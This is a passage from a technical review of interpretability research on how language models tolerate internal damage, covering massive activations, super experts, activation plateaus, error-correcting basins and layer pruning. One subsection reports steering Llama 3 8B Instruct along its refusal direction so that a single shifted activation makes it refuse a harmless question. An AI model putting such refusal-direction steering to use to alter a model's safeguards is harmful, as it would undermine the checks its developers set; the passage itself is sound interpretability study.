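The paper's other checks do not settle the question either. It reports that masking changed the normalisation values by exactly zero on average in every model tested. This is surprising, because a model computes these values from the stream that masking alters, and the paper does not explain it. The researchers may have compared the learned weights of the normalisation step, which masking cannot change. They also removed the normalisation from one layer at a time in Llama-3.2-1B, and the masked model's perplexity never fell below 66,000. But the other layers kept their normalisation, and the paper gives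 no figures for the unmasked model with one layer's normalisation removed.

The scaling experiment gives some support to the scale explanation. Reversing the sign of the critical activations in Llama-3.3-70B gave a perplexity of 25.8, compared with 3.85 million for setting them to zero. The root mean square ignores signs, so reversing an activation can keep the scale roughly intact, while setting it to zero cannot. If the neurons mainly carried information in their signs, reversal should have been at least as harmful as zeroing. Reversal still did some damage, which suggests that the size of the activations is not all that matters.

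The ranking may also favour neurons that affect scale, because it measures absolute changes and an activation of 1,000 has more room to change than an activation of 1. However, when the researchers ranked neurons by activation size, masking up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked neurons raised perplexity much less than masking the critical set.

A model may depend on the scale it learned in training even if other scales would have worked equally well. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that the size of massive activations varies largely independently of perplexity across training settings. Two models with perplexities of 10.1 and 10.2 had largest activations of 3,818 and 2,723. In a finished model, however, later layers have adapted to one size. The two explanations can also both be true, because a very large activation might both set the scale and help attention heads find the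 first token.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP block with a set of smaller blocks called experts. A router chooses a few experts to run for each token. Su and colleagues found that certain experts, which they call super experts, produce the massive activations in these models. Removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated its massive activations, raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, and lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing random experts had almost no effect.

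Perplexity can greatly understate the harm. Su and colleagues removed ten of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 79.3% to zero. This may be because the problems require long answers, in which small errors can accumulate.

Su and colleagues report that attention sinks collapse without the super experts, whereas Yu and colleagues found that sinks persist without a super weight. Removing a whole expert is a larger change, which may explain part of the difference. But Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, found that single weights can affect the sinks in Qwen3. In this informal test for the company Ceramic, he zeroed candidate super weights in four mixture-of-experts models. Only Qwen3 could no longer write coherent text, and its attention to the first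 token fell. Its three critical weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Wesel suggests that Qwen3's training lets experts specialise more than usual, but he did not test this. The other three models had activation spikes that he could not trace to a single weight, so his method may have missed critical weights in them.

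## Small disturbances that later layers cancel

Ordinary activations show a steep threshold similar to the one found for critical neurons. Shifting an activation in an ordinary direction barely changes the output up to a point, and then changes it a great deal. The region of activation space where the output barely changes is called a stable region. To look for one, an experimenter saves the residual stream at one token after an early layer, moves it a short distance, runs the remaining layers on the result, and records how far the output shifts. Repeating this with longer moves gives a curve of output shift against distance. If the curve is flat at first and then climbs steeply, the original activation lies in a stable region, and the steep part marks the region's edge. Researchers call the flat part an activation plateau. These experiments leave every part of the network in place, unlike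 the ablations used to study self-repair.

### How a disturbance grows or shrinks with depth

Suppose every layer multiplies the size of a disturbance by the same factor g. After L layers its size is

δ_L = g^L · δ₀

In a 32-layer model such as Pythia 6.9B, a factor of 0.9 per layer shrinks a disturbance to about 3% of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 enlarges it about 21 times. A small difference in the per-layer factor can therefore determine whether a disturbance fades or grows large.

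Physicists measure such growth with the Lyapunov exponent, the logarithm of the average factor per step. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, apply it to networks by treating each layer as a step in time:

λ = (1/L) · ln( δ_L / δ₀ )

The disturbance shrinks if the exponent is negative and grows if it is positive. For example, a factor of 0.9 has an exponent of −0.105, and a factor of 1.1 has an exponent of 0.095.

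Before training, a network's weights are random, and the exponent depends mainly on how widely they are spread. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) analysed such networks mathematically and distinguished an ordered phase from a chaotic one. *Opening the Black Box* (2024) explains that information about the input fails to get through in either phase, because correlations between signals die out in the ordered phase and noise washes them out in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues found that a random network can be trained only if information can travel through it, so very deep networks have to start near the border between the phases, known as the edge of chaos. Some growth of small differences is also useful, because a network has to separate inputs that look alike. Storm and colleagues cite *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks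 through transient chaos* (2016) as finding that the ability to untangle complicated data increases exponentially with depth.

In a very wide random network, the exponent is nearly the same for every input, so one factor describes the whole network fairly well. But one factor can't describe a plateau with a sharp edge, because if every disturbance grew by the same factor, the output would shift in proportion to the size of the move. A plateau requires little growth near the original activation and much more at the edge.

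An invented layer shows how this can happen. The stream is a single number x, and the layer computes

f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³

Prompt A gives x = −1 and prompt B gives x = 1, and the layer leaves both values unchanged. It multiplies small disturbances by 1.5 near x = 0 and almost erases them near x = −1 or x = 1. For starting points between A and B, the table shows their position along the line from A to B after several passes through the same layer.

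| Start | After 1 layer | After 4 layers | After 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 73.7% | 99.9% |

Eight layers turn the path from A to B into two plateaus with a cliff between them. The growth factor averaged over the path is still exactly 1, because the two ends stay where they are, so the average does not reveal this change.

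Storm and colleagues found this kind of variation in small trained classifiers, though they disturbed the input rather than an inner layer. One of their networks had 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons and recognised handwritten digits with 98.88% accuracy. The exponents were small or negative for typical examples of each digit and much larger for images between two digits, which the network also misclassified more often. When the researchers gradually changed a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary and then fell. In a simpler two-class task, the exponents centred on zero after training, for all three initial spreads of the weights. An average near zero can therefore include strong contraction for some inputs and strong growth for others. The contrast was clearest in deep, narrow networks and disappeared as the layers became wider.

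### Plateaus in language models

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took real activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions. The KL divergence from the undisturbed prediction barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They found no such plateau when they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution, so the model's tolerance to disturbance varies across activation space.

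Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved one real activation towards another. They used models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Let A and B be the streams that two prompts produce at their last token after the first layer. The researchers replaced A with A + t(B − A), for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured

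d(t) = ‖ F(A) − F(A + t(B − A)) ‖

where F(X) is the stream after the last layer when the rest of the network runs on X. They did this for 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The typical curve was flat at both ends and steep in between, and it was steeper in larger models.

In untrained models the curve was close to a straight line, and it became steeper during training. Plateaus therefore develop through training. Janiak and colleagues also mapped flat slices of activation space in OLMo-7B at several stages of training. At first the outputs blended smoothly into each other, but they later formed distinct areas with sharp borders. Some of these areas then seemed to split in two. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

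The regions are large compared with polytopes, the small cells of activation space in which the same neurons are on. These cells exist because each neuron in many networks is roughly either on or off. As activations moved from one prompt's to another's in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer alone switched on or off, but the output usually jumped only once.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to meaning. Changing the last word of "The house at the end of the street was very" to "in" produced a jump. Changing "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line, which they take as a sign that both prompts lie in the same region. But untrained models also give straight lines, and these curves plot each distance as a share of the final distance, so they don't show whether the total change was small. The examples also fit the idea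 that the regions correspond to the predicted next word. One of the dissimilar pairs differs only in whether someone picks up the phone to call "her" or "him". These words are close in meaning, but the model's top prediction is "mom" after one and a full stop after the other.

The plateaus seem to come from the MLP blocks. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, fixed the output of every attention block in GPT-2 Large at its average over the path between two prompts, and the plateaus changed little. When they did the same to the MLP blocks, the plateaus vanished. Each further layer made the plateaus flatter and the edge sharper. The number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement mattered more than their position in the network, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect. A version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation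 gave almost the same curves, so normalisation is not needed to maintain plateaus. However, that version had been adapted from a normal GPT-2 Large, so normalisation could still have helped to create them.

### Why feature directions might be special

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of the theory of superposition, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so every active feature also produces a faint false signal along other directions. If the model computes with features stored this way, the false signals could build up from layer to layer unless later layers suppress faint signals and pass on strong ones.

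The theory predicts both plateaus and that a disturbance along a single feature will start to have an effect at a smaller size than one spread over many features. In GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel found that moves towards another real activation changed the output after a shorter distance than moves in random directions. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a better baseline for such comparisons. Heimersheim later became less confident in the earlier result because the better baseline might explain much of the difference.

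In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) compared disturbances along candidate feature directions with disturbances along mixtures of those directions. If the network uses the candidates as features, a disturbance along a mixture of two should affect it less than a disturbance along either one alone. They call this property feature-specific error correction.

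They disturbed an activation a by rotating it towards a direction d, of length 1 and perpendicular to a:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d

The rotation keeps the activation's length constant, which separates the effect of direction from the effect of size. The researchers usually rotated the stream after an early layer and measured how far it had moved by the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest distance that both directions could reach on their own.

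They built their main candidates from contrasting prompts. The direction for gender, for example, is the average difference between activations on sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 such directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages, and tested the 318 pairs with little overlap.

A mixture of two directions has the form cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂. An angle φ of 0° gives only d₁, 90° gives only d₂, and 45° gives an even mix. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that the network's response depends on the sum of the disturbance's components along the two directions, each raised to a power p and given its own weight. The response then crosses the threshold at an angle α that satisfies

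( sin α · cos φ / sin α₁ )^p + ( sin α · sin φ / sin α₂ )^p = 1

where α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles for each direction alone. This is the equation of a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse for p = 2 and bulges outwards towards a rectangle as p increases. The researchers measured α for many mixtures and chose the p that fitted best.

To see what p means, take two equally sensitive directions, so that α₁ = α₂, and mix them evenly. At 45° the sine and cosine are both 1/√2, and the equation becomes

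2 · ( sin α / (√2 · sin α₁) )^p = 1

Solving for the ratio of the sines gives

sin α / sin α₁ = √2 · 2^(−1/p) = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

For p = 2 the ratio is 1, so the mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone. For p = 2.4 the ratio is about 1.06, so if each direction alone broke the plateau at 30°, the mixture would break it at about 32°. For very large p the ratio approaches 1.41 and the mixture's angle in this example approaches 45°, because the response depends only on the larger component.

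The table shows the fitted exponents in Gemma-2-9B, the researchers' main model. They found the MELBO directions by searching for small changes that have the largest effect on a later layer. Principal components are the directions in which ordinary activations vary most. The random differences come from pairs of unrelated texts, averaged the same way as the contrastive directions.

| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
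|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal component | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The evidence is strongest for the contrastive directions. Their exponent, p, also stayed above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the measure of the response. When they gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The evidence for the MELBO directions is weaker because their interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps with those of the controls. Gemma-2-9B evidently has plateaus, so Janiak and colleagues' finding that Gemma is an exception may not apply to every Gemma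 model or method.

### What an exponent above 2 means for superposition

With p = 2, a network cannot be more sensitive to each of a large number of features than to their mixtures. Its response depends on a quadratic form, which has no more independent axes than the stream has dimensions, whereas superposition requires many more features than that. If all the axes are equally sensitive, every mixture is as sensitive as a feature; otherwise, some mixtures are more sensitive than the weaker features. For example, if two perpendicular features have sensitivities of 4 and 1, their even mixture has a sensitivity of 2.5. An exponent above 2 removes this limit on the number of features, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim regard it as necessary for correcting errors in superposition.

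An exponent slightly above 2 gives only weak protection. In the same example with p = 2.4, the mixture's sensitivity is 5 · 2^(−1.2), or about 2.2, which is more than twice that of the weaker feature. The true exponent may be higher, because the contrastive directions are probably only approximations of the model's features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in a small artificial network whose features they knew. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. They put little weight on the exact values because the network has only two layers and an unusual activation function.

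An exponent above 2 does not prove that a model uses superposition, because a network with fewer features than dimensions would also produce one if each feature had its own threshold. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximised the exponent p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also point out that natural activations may lie on a curved surface, and later layers might push disturbed activations back towards it. This would create plateaus without any mechanism for separate features, but it would not by itself explain why the contrastive directions differ from the random differences.

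### Natural activations and the barriers between them

If later layers push activations back towards natural ones, they should treat natural and artificial activations differently. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested this by combining feature directions from a sparse autoencoder into artificial activations. When these matched real activations in how common their features were and in the angles between them, moving a real activation towards them had a similar effect to moving it towards another real activation. But the plateaus, where small disturbances barely change the output, were less pronounced around the artificial activations than around real ones. Real activations therefore seem to have some structure that a combination of features matched in these ways lacks.

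Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied the difference in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew a circle in activation space, centred on the origin and passing through an activation x:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · ( cos θ · x̂ + sin θ · u )

Here x̂ is the direction of x, and u is a perpendicular direction. The point at θ = 0 is x, and the point at θ = 180° is −x. The researchers passed every point on the circle through one or more layers, which turned the circle into a distorted loop. They measured how much longer or shorter each point's vector became, and how fast the output moved as θ changed. A low speed means the layers stretch that part of the circle relatively little. The researchers call a dip in the speed between two peaks a basin.

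The comparison used artificial activations, made by shuffling each coordinate's values among natural activations or by drawing from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Natural activations usually grew longer from layer to layer, while artificial ones often became shorter. At the best layer of each model, growth alone distinguished natural activations from the normally distributed ones with a score of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the last layers of Llama and Qwen, the score fell to about 0.5. As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of natural ones.

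Artificial activations often lay in basins too, so a basin around a single activation was not a reliable sign that it was natural. Natural and artificial activations differed more clearly when circles drawn through two activations were passed through several layers. Two natural activations usually had a peak in speed between them, which Finlayson and colleagues call a velocity barrier, while two artificial ones tended to share a basin. The height of the barrier separated natural from artificial pairs with scores of 0.938 to 0.996. The layers therefore seem to keep natural activations apart while stretching the space around each one less.

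### Steering from one basin to another

If different behaviours have different basins, steering might work by moving an activation from one basin to another. Finlayson and colleagues looked for basins along the refusal direction of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which they computed from the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. They used "Why is the sky blue?" as a harmless request and "How do I poison someone?" as a harmful one. At many positions in the model's replies, they found two basins, one containing the activations from the refusal and the other containing those from the helpful answer.

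The researchers then moved only the first activation of the reply to the harmless question into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations at later tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin. A single change can therefore be enough to start a refusal, but this result gives little evidence about how often a model would recover during a longer reply. The published maps cover only these two requests, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

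Finlayson and colleagues tested languages more thoroughly. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text lay in three separate basins, and the English one was by far the largest. Adding the difference between the average Chinese and average English activations often made the model continue an English text in Chinese. Adding this difference at a fixed strength could move some activations too far and others not far enough, so the researchers adjusted the strength for each token so that the activation landed where speed was lowest in the neighbouring basin.

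They compared this adaptive method with an untuned strength, the best fixed strength found on 1,000 test activations, and an ideal method that tries different strengths for each token and keeps the best. The table gives the percentages of most probable next tokens that were clearly Chinese and clearly not Chinese. The rest, such as punctuation, could belong to either language.

| Method | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese |
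|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Ideal | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

Finlayson and colleagues report a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens and a 4% increase in Chinese ones. These are relative changes on the other web text, where the adaptive method gained 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points over the best fixed strength, closing about two fifths of the gap to the ideal method. On Wikipedia, the gains were at most about one point and closed only about a tenth of the gap. The differences are statistically significant, so a basin's position helps in choosing a strength. However, the comparison includes no other practical method that sets the strength for each token, so part of the advantage may come simply from varying the strength between tokens.

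### Error correction or only contraction

Error correction has to remove disturbances while keeping the differences that matter. Shrinking every difference equally would not achieve this. If each layer multiplied every difference by 0.9, a disturbance would shrink to about 3% of its original size after 32 layers, but so would the difference between any two prompts. The results of Janiak and colleagues partly fit the definition of error correction, since the output moves little near either prompt but still moves the whole distance between them. The barriers that Finlayson and colleagues found also suggest that the layers shrink some differences more than others.

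The growth of the residual stream does not by itself explain plateaus. If the stream becomes ten times as long while a disturbance stays the same size, the disturbance falls from 10% of the stream's length to 1%, even though no layer has cancelled it. This dilution would reduce large and small disturbances by the same factor, so the curve would still be a straight line.

The conversion of scores into probabilities can create a plateau, but it does not account for the ones in these experiments. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, show how this works in an ideal classifier with two equally common classes, each spread evenly around its own centre. If the classifier minimises cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, its score is proportional to the distance r from the boundary between the classes:

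score = k · r
probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·r))

The score changes at the same rate everywhere, while the probability changes fastest at the boundary and hardly at all far from it. Moving the score from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but moving it from 6 to 8 raises the probability only from 0.998 to 0.9997. An experimenter who measured only probabilities would therefore find plateaus that no earlier layer had produced. Janiak and colleagues measured the stream before this conversion, as did Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in their main experiments, so the plateaus in those measurements must have come from earlier layers.

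It is less clear whether the layers are correcting errors in the sense that the theory of superposition requires. A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's report objected that plateaus should appear in any model that behaves correctly, with or without superposition. Slightly different prompts often call for the same continuation, so a good model should respond to them similarly. Heimersheim answered that the results still need some explanation in terms of error correction. The objection plausibly explains why training would favour plateaus, but not how the layers produce them. The exponents above 2 fit the superposition theory, although the effect is small. A decisive test would have to show that later layers remove faint signals along known features and keep strong ones, but nobody knows the true features of a large language model.

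### Attractors in a network of finite depth

In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system approaches if it runs forever. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. The invented layer has attractors at −1 and 1 because it can be applied repeatedly. A transformer runs each of its layers once, and each layer has different weights, so it has no long-run behaviour and no attractors in the strict sense.

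Measurements over a finite number of steps can still be informative. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) studies classifiers whose state changes continuously over a fixed period instead of layer by layer. Ridges of high disturbance growth coincided with the decision boundaries, whether the rule of change stayed fixed or varied over time. But such results depend on which output the experimenter measures. Panahi and colleagues prove that in their two-class example, growth peaks at the boundary when measured in probabilities, but not when measured in the scores of a classifier trained with cross-entropy. With more than two classes, growth can be lowest at a boundary.

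The basins that Finlayson and colleagues describe are dips in speed over a few layers, which show only that the layers stretch one part of the circle less than the parts around it. Nearby activations could still be moving apart there, just more slowly than elsewhere, so these are not basins of attraction in the strict sense. The gradual change in the artificial activations is better evidence of attraction. So is Shinkle and Heimersheim's observation that points between two prompts move towards one or the other as they pass through GPT-2 Large.

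The network can also cancel less of a disturbance that enters near its end, because only a few layers remain to shrink it. When Janiak and colleagues moved activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curve still had a clear jump in the middle but rose more gradually.

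## Which abilities survive damage

A damaged language model can lose one ability and keep another. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested the pruned models on GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems), HumanEval+ (short Python functions) and XSUM (summaries of news articles). Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and code, but summarisation stayed mostly stable. Summarisation failed mainly when removing a layer damaged the model's writing in general. The layers whose removal did the most harm differed between models and between tasks.

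This is compatible with the high top-1 agreement that Lad and colleagues found after deleting a layer, because a single token changed to a wrong digit can make a worked solution fail.

Fluency and correctness can also fail separately. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often the damaged models repeated four-token sequences and how similar their answers were. Near the sharpest drops in mathematics and code scores, Qwen and Llama still produced largely fluent text. By contrast, when Mistral lost layer 24, it gave valid answers but then kept generating text, so repetition rose while its task scores held steady.

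Performance on harder problems seems to be even more fragile. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from Qwen3-8B, starting with those that change the residual stream least. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, declined gradually. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems take the model thousands of tokens, collapsed after one layer was removed and was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. Somewhat inconsistently, the paper also reports that Qwen3-8B performed fairly well without one layer and broke down at two or three. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, so small differences in accuracy on it mean little.

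Wang and colleagues also varied how many tokens the models could use for reasoning, from 512 to 8,192. The intact models improved with more tokens, but Qwen3-8B with two or three layers removed hardly did. In many failures, the model got stuck repeating itself. With one layer removed, s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model, correctly found that a problem involved the prime number 17, but then repeated one statement about divisibility over and over.

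### Choosing an answer and writing one

In most multiple-choice tests, the testing program compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options and counts the highest as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This makes the tests lenient, because damage that lowers the probability of every option equally doesn't change the answer. OLMo-7B, for example, still did fairly well on such a test without its super weights.

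*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how the scoring method affects the results. The researchers removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways. Two methods compared probabilities, and the third let the model write until it reached an answer. Under the first two, only removing the earliest layers lowered accuracy much. Under the third, removing middle and deep layers also lowered it substantially.

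The questions and the damage were the same, so the scoring method must account for the difference. Song and colleagues conclude that writing an answer needs deeper layers for reasoning and for consistency over long stretches of text. Their experiment does not distinguish this from a more mundane possibility, that a damaged model still favours the right option but doesn't state it in a form the grader accepts.

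They also compared two multiple-choice tests on Llama 3.1 8B, scored by probability. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and MathQA consists of mathematical word problems. Removing an early layer lowered HellaSwag accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while removing a middle or late layer made almost no difference. On MathQA, removing an early or middle layer lowered accuracy, but never by more than about 6 points. A low starting score could have limited how far MathQA accuracy could fall.

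Looking up a value in a list of key–value pairs depended on even fewer layers. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while accuracy stayed nearly perfect after removing any single later layer. An older Llama model also depended on some of its middle layers, so this pattern may not hold across models.

The choice of measure matters just as much when the input is damaged. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of the characters in GPT-2's input, its continuation moved further from the original than when they replaced 30% of the tokens (a distance of 0.88 against 0.58). But the average negative log-likelihood was worse for the replaced tokens (8.6 against 7.2). They also compared four GPT-2 models with two Qwen2.5 models, and the results were only partly consistent. Relative to clean text, replacing tokens raised the negative log-likelihood more in the Qwen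 models, while shuffling tokens raised it more in the GPT-2 models. These experiments didn't test internal damage directly, but they give a reason not to rank disturbances, or models, by a single measure.

### Why long answers are fragile

Long answers can fail even if damage affects every kind of task equally. Suppose a solution takes n steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole solution is right is

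P = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% |

Damage that lowers the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99% would be almost invisible in a one-step test, but it would lower the chance of getting 100 steps in a row right from about 90% to 37%. This could make a model's AIME score collapse while its MMLU score stays stable, even if no layer specialises in reasoning.

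Real steps are not independent, and the errors this introduces go in both directions. The exact chance of a flawless solution is

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

where each p is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were. The figure of 37% assumes that every one of these equals 0.99, for every problem. But suppose that the model never slips on half of the problems and is 98% reliable per step on the other half. The average reliability is still 99%, but the share of 100-step solutions that succeed is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 57%.

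A model can also correct its mistakes during a solution, so the final answer may be right more often than the formula predicts. Loops have the opposite effect, because once a model has repeated a sentence several times, it becomes more likely to repeat it again and may never return to the problem. Damage that hinders self-correction would therefore hurt long answers in a way that p does not capture.

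Errors can also be systematic. If damage has destroyed the model's ability to do one kind of step, every solution that needs that step will fail, however short it is. Repeated attempts can help distinguish systematic errors from random slips. A model that succeeds 37% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, whereas a model that can't do a necessary step will keep failing.

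*Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (Song and Zheng, 2026) made this comparison on two mathematics and two coding tests, giving models up to 2,048 attempts at each mathematics problem and 512 at each coding problem. Accuracy is the success rate of a single attempt, and coverage is the share of problems solved at least once. The table shows how much accuracy and coverage two mixture-of-experts models kept after losing half of their experts, and how much coverage they kept after losing about half of their layers instead.

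| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without half of the experts | 92.8% | 75.8% |
| Coverage without half of the experts | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| Coverage without half of the layers | 9.4% | 5.4% |

Removing experts made correct answers rarer, but models could still solve almost every problem given enough attempts. Removing layers seems to have destroyed abilities, or made correct answers so rare that hundreds of attempts didn't produce one. The comparison is uneven because a model that loses half its experts still runs the same number per token, so it does nearly as much computation as before, while a model that loses half its layers does far less.

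High coverage can also overstate a model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would hit the right one within 2,048 attempts about 87% of the time. Coding problems are much harder to solve by luck. Even where coverage survives damage, reaching it can take many more attempts. With 80% of its experts removed, the Qwen model needed 1,319 attempts per AIME problem to reach 90% of the intact model's coverage, compared with 20 for the intact model.

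Song and Zheng's most direct evidence for accumulating errors comes from coding problems that the intact Qwen model solved on every attempt. After they removed 30% of the width of the model's MLP blocks, its success rate fell to 30% on the half of these problems with the longest original answers (14 problems). The damaged model still solved each of the 14 at least once, and only 2% of its answers reached the length limit. More generally, the length of the original answers helped predict which problems the damaged model would do worse on, even among problems that the intact model had solved equally often. The strength of this relation varied with the task and the type of pruning. Problems with long answers may also be harder in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

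### Do particular layers do arithmetic?

The rival explanation is that mathematics fails because certain layers perform it. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set single layers to zero in several versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy in mathematics by 60–80%, while the largest drops on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, were 10–30%. They infer that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers. But TriviaQA answers are a few words long, so errors accumulating over longer mathematical answers would produce the same contrast. They also assume that if removing a part destroys a behaviour, that part performs it, an assumption that was wrong for the transistors of the game-playing microprocessor.

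Shrestha and colleagues, a team that overlaps with this one, designed a test that removes the difference in length. They gave models 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and looked only at the first token of the answer. They measured the probability of the correct digit and how often it ranked first. In Llama, removing layers near the middle substantially lowered both. The models wrote no reasoning steps before answering, so errors accumulating across steps can't explain the loss. The layers whose removal hurt arithmetic also tended to be those whose removal hurt performance on GSM8K.

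The damaged models' written solutions contain the same sort of error. In one word problem, a pruned model correctly worked out that Gary has 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day each, but computed 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and got 2,448 instead of 2,548.

The test doesn't quite isolate the arithmetic in a chain of thought. To answer (7 + 5) − 6 in one token, a model has to do two operations before it writes anything, whereas in a written solution it could write 12 first. This makes the test harder in one respect than the steps of a typical word problem. The intact Llama model got only about 60% of these problems right, but 79.3% of GSM8K. Shrestha and colleagues treat the arithmetic loss that remains after retraining as a lower bound on the errors in longer problems, but this doesn't follow if the model can avoid the difficulty by writing down intermediate results.

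Song and colleagues also found that removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B could lower GSM8K accuracy by more than 50 points. Within layer 35, removing any one of certain attention heads, which they call reasoning heads, lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most others had little effect. However, layer 35 is the last layer, since the numbering starts at 0. Only one MLP block follows its heads, so they can't pass intermediate results to later layers for the current token. They might instead help to turn a finished computation into the right output. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, removing any single head in the three layers tested lowered accuracy by no more than about 3 points, so not all models depend so heavily on single heads.

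The most likely explanation combines the two. Losing a layer makes some operations less reliable, and a long answer gives the model many chances to get one of them wrong. Accumulating errors alone can't explain the failures on the first answer token. Shrestha and colleagues also found that removing layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B greatly increased the number of unbalanced brackets in code, which lost arithmetic doesn't explain. The missing layer may have performed the affected operations itself, or its absence may have spoiled the input to the layers that did.

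### What retraining recovers

Shrestha and colleagues also removed about a quarter of the layers from four models, then tried to repair the damage by training each pruned model on the intact model's answers to a large set of prompts. The table shows the retrained models' scores as percentages of the intact models' scores. MBPP+ is a second coding test, in which the model gets only a description in words.

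| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90 | 98 | 55 | 91 |
| Summaries (XSUM) | 88 | 75 | 86 | 7 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 26 | 76 | 33 | 40 |
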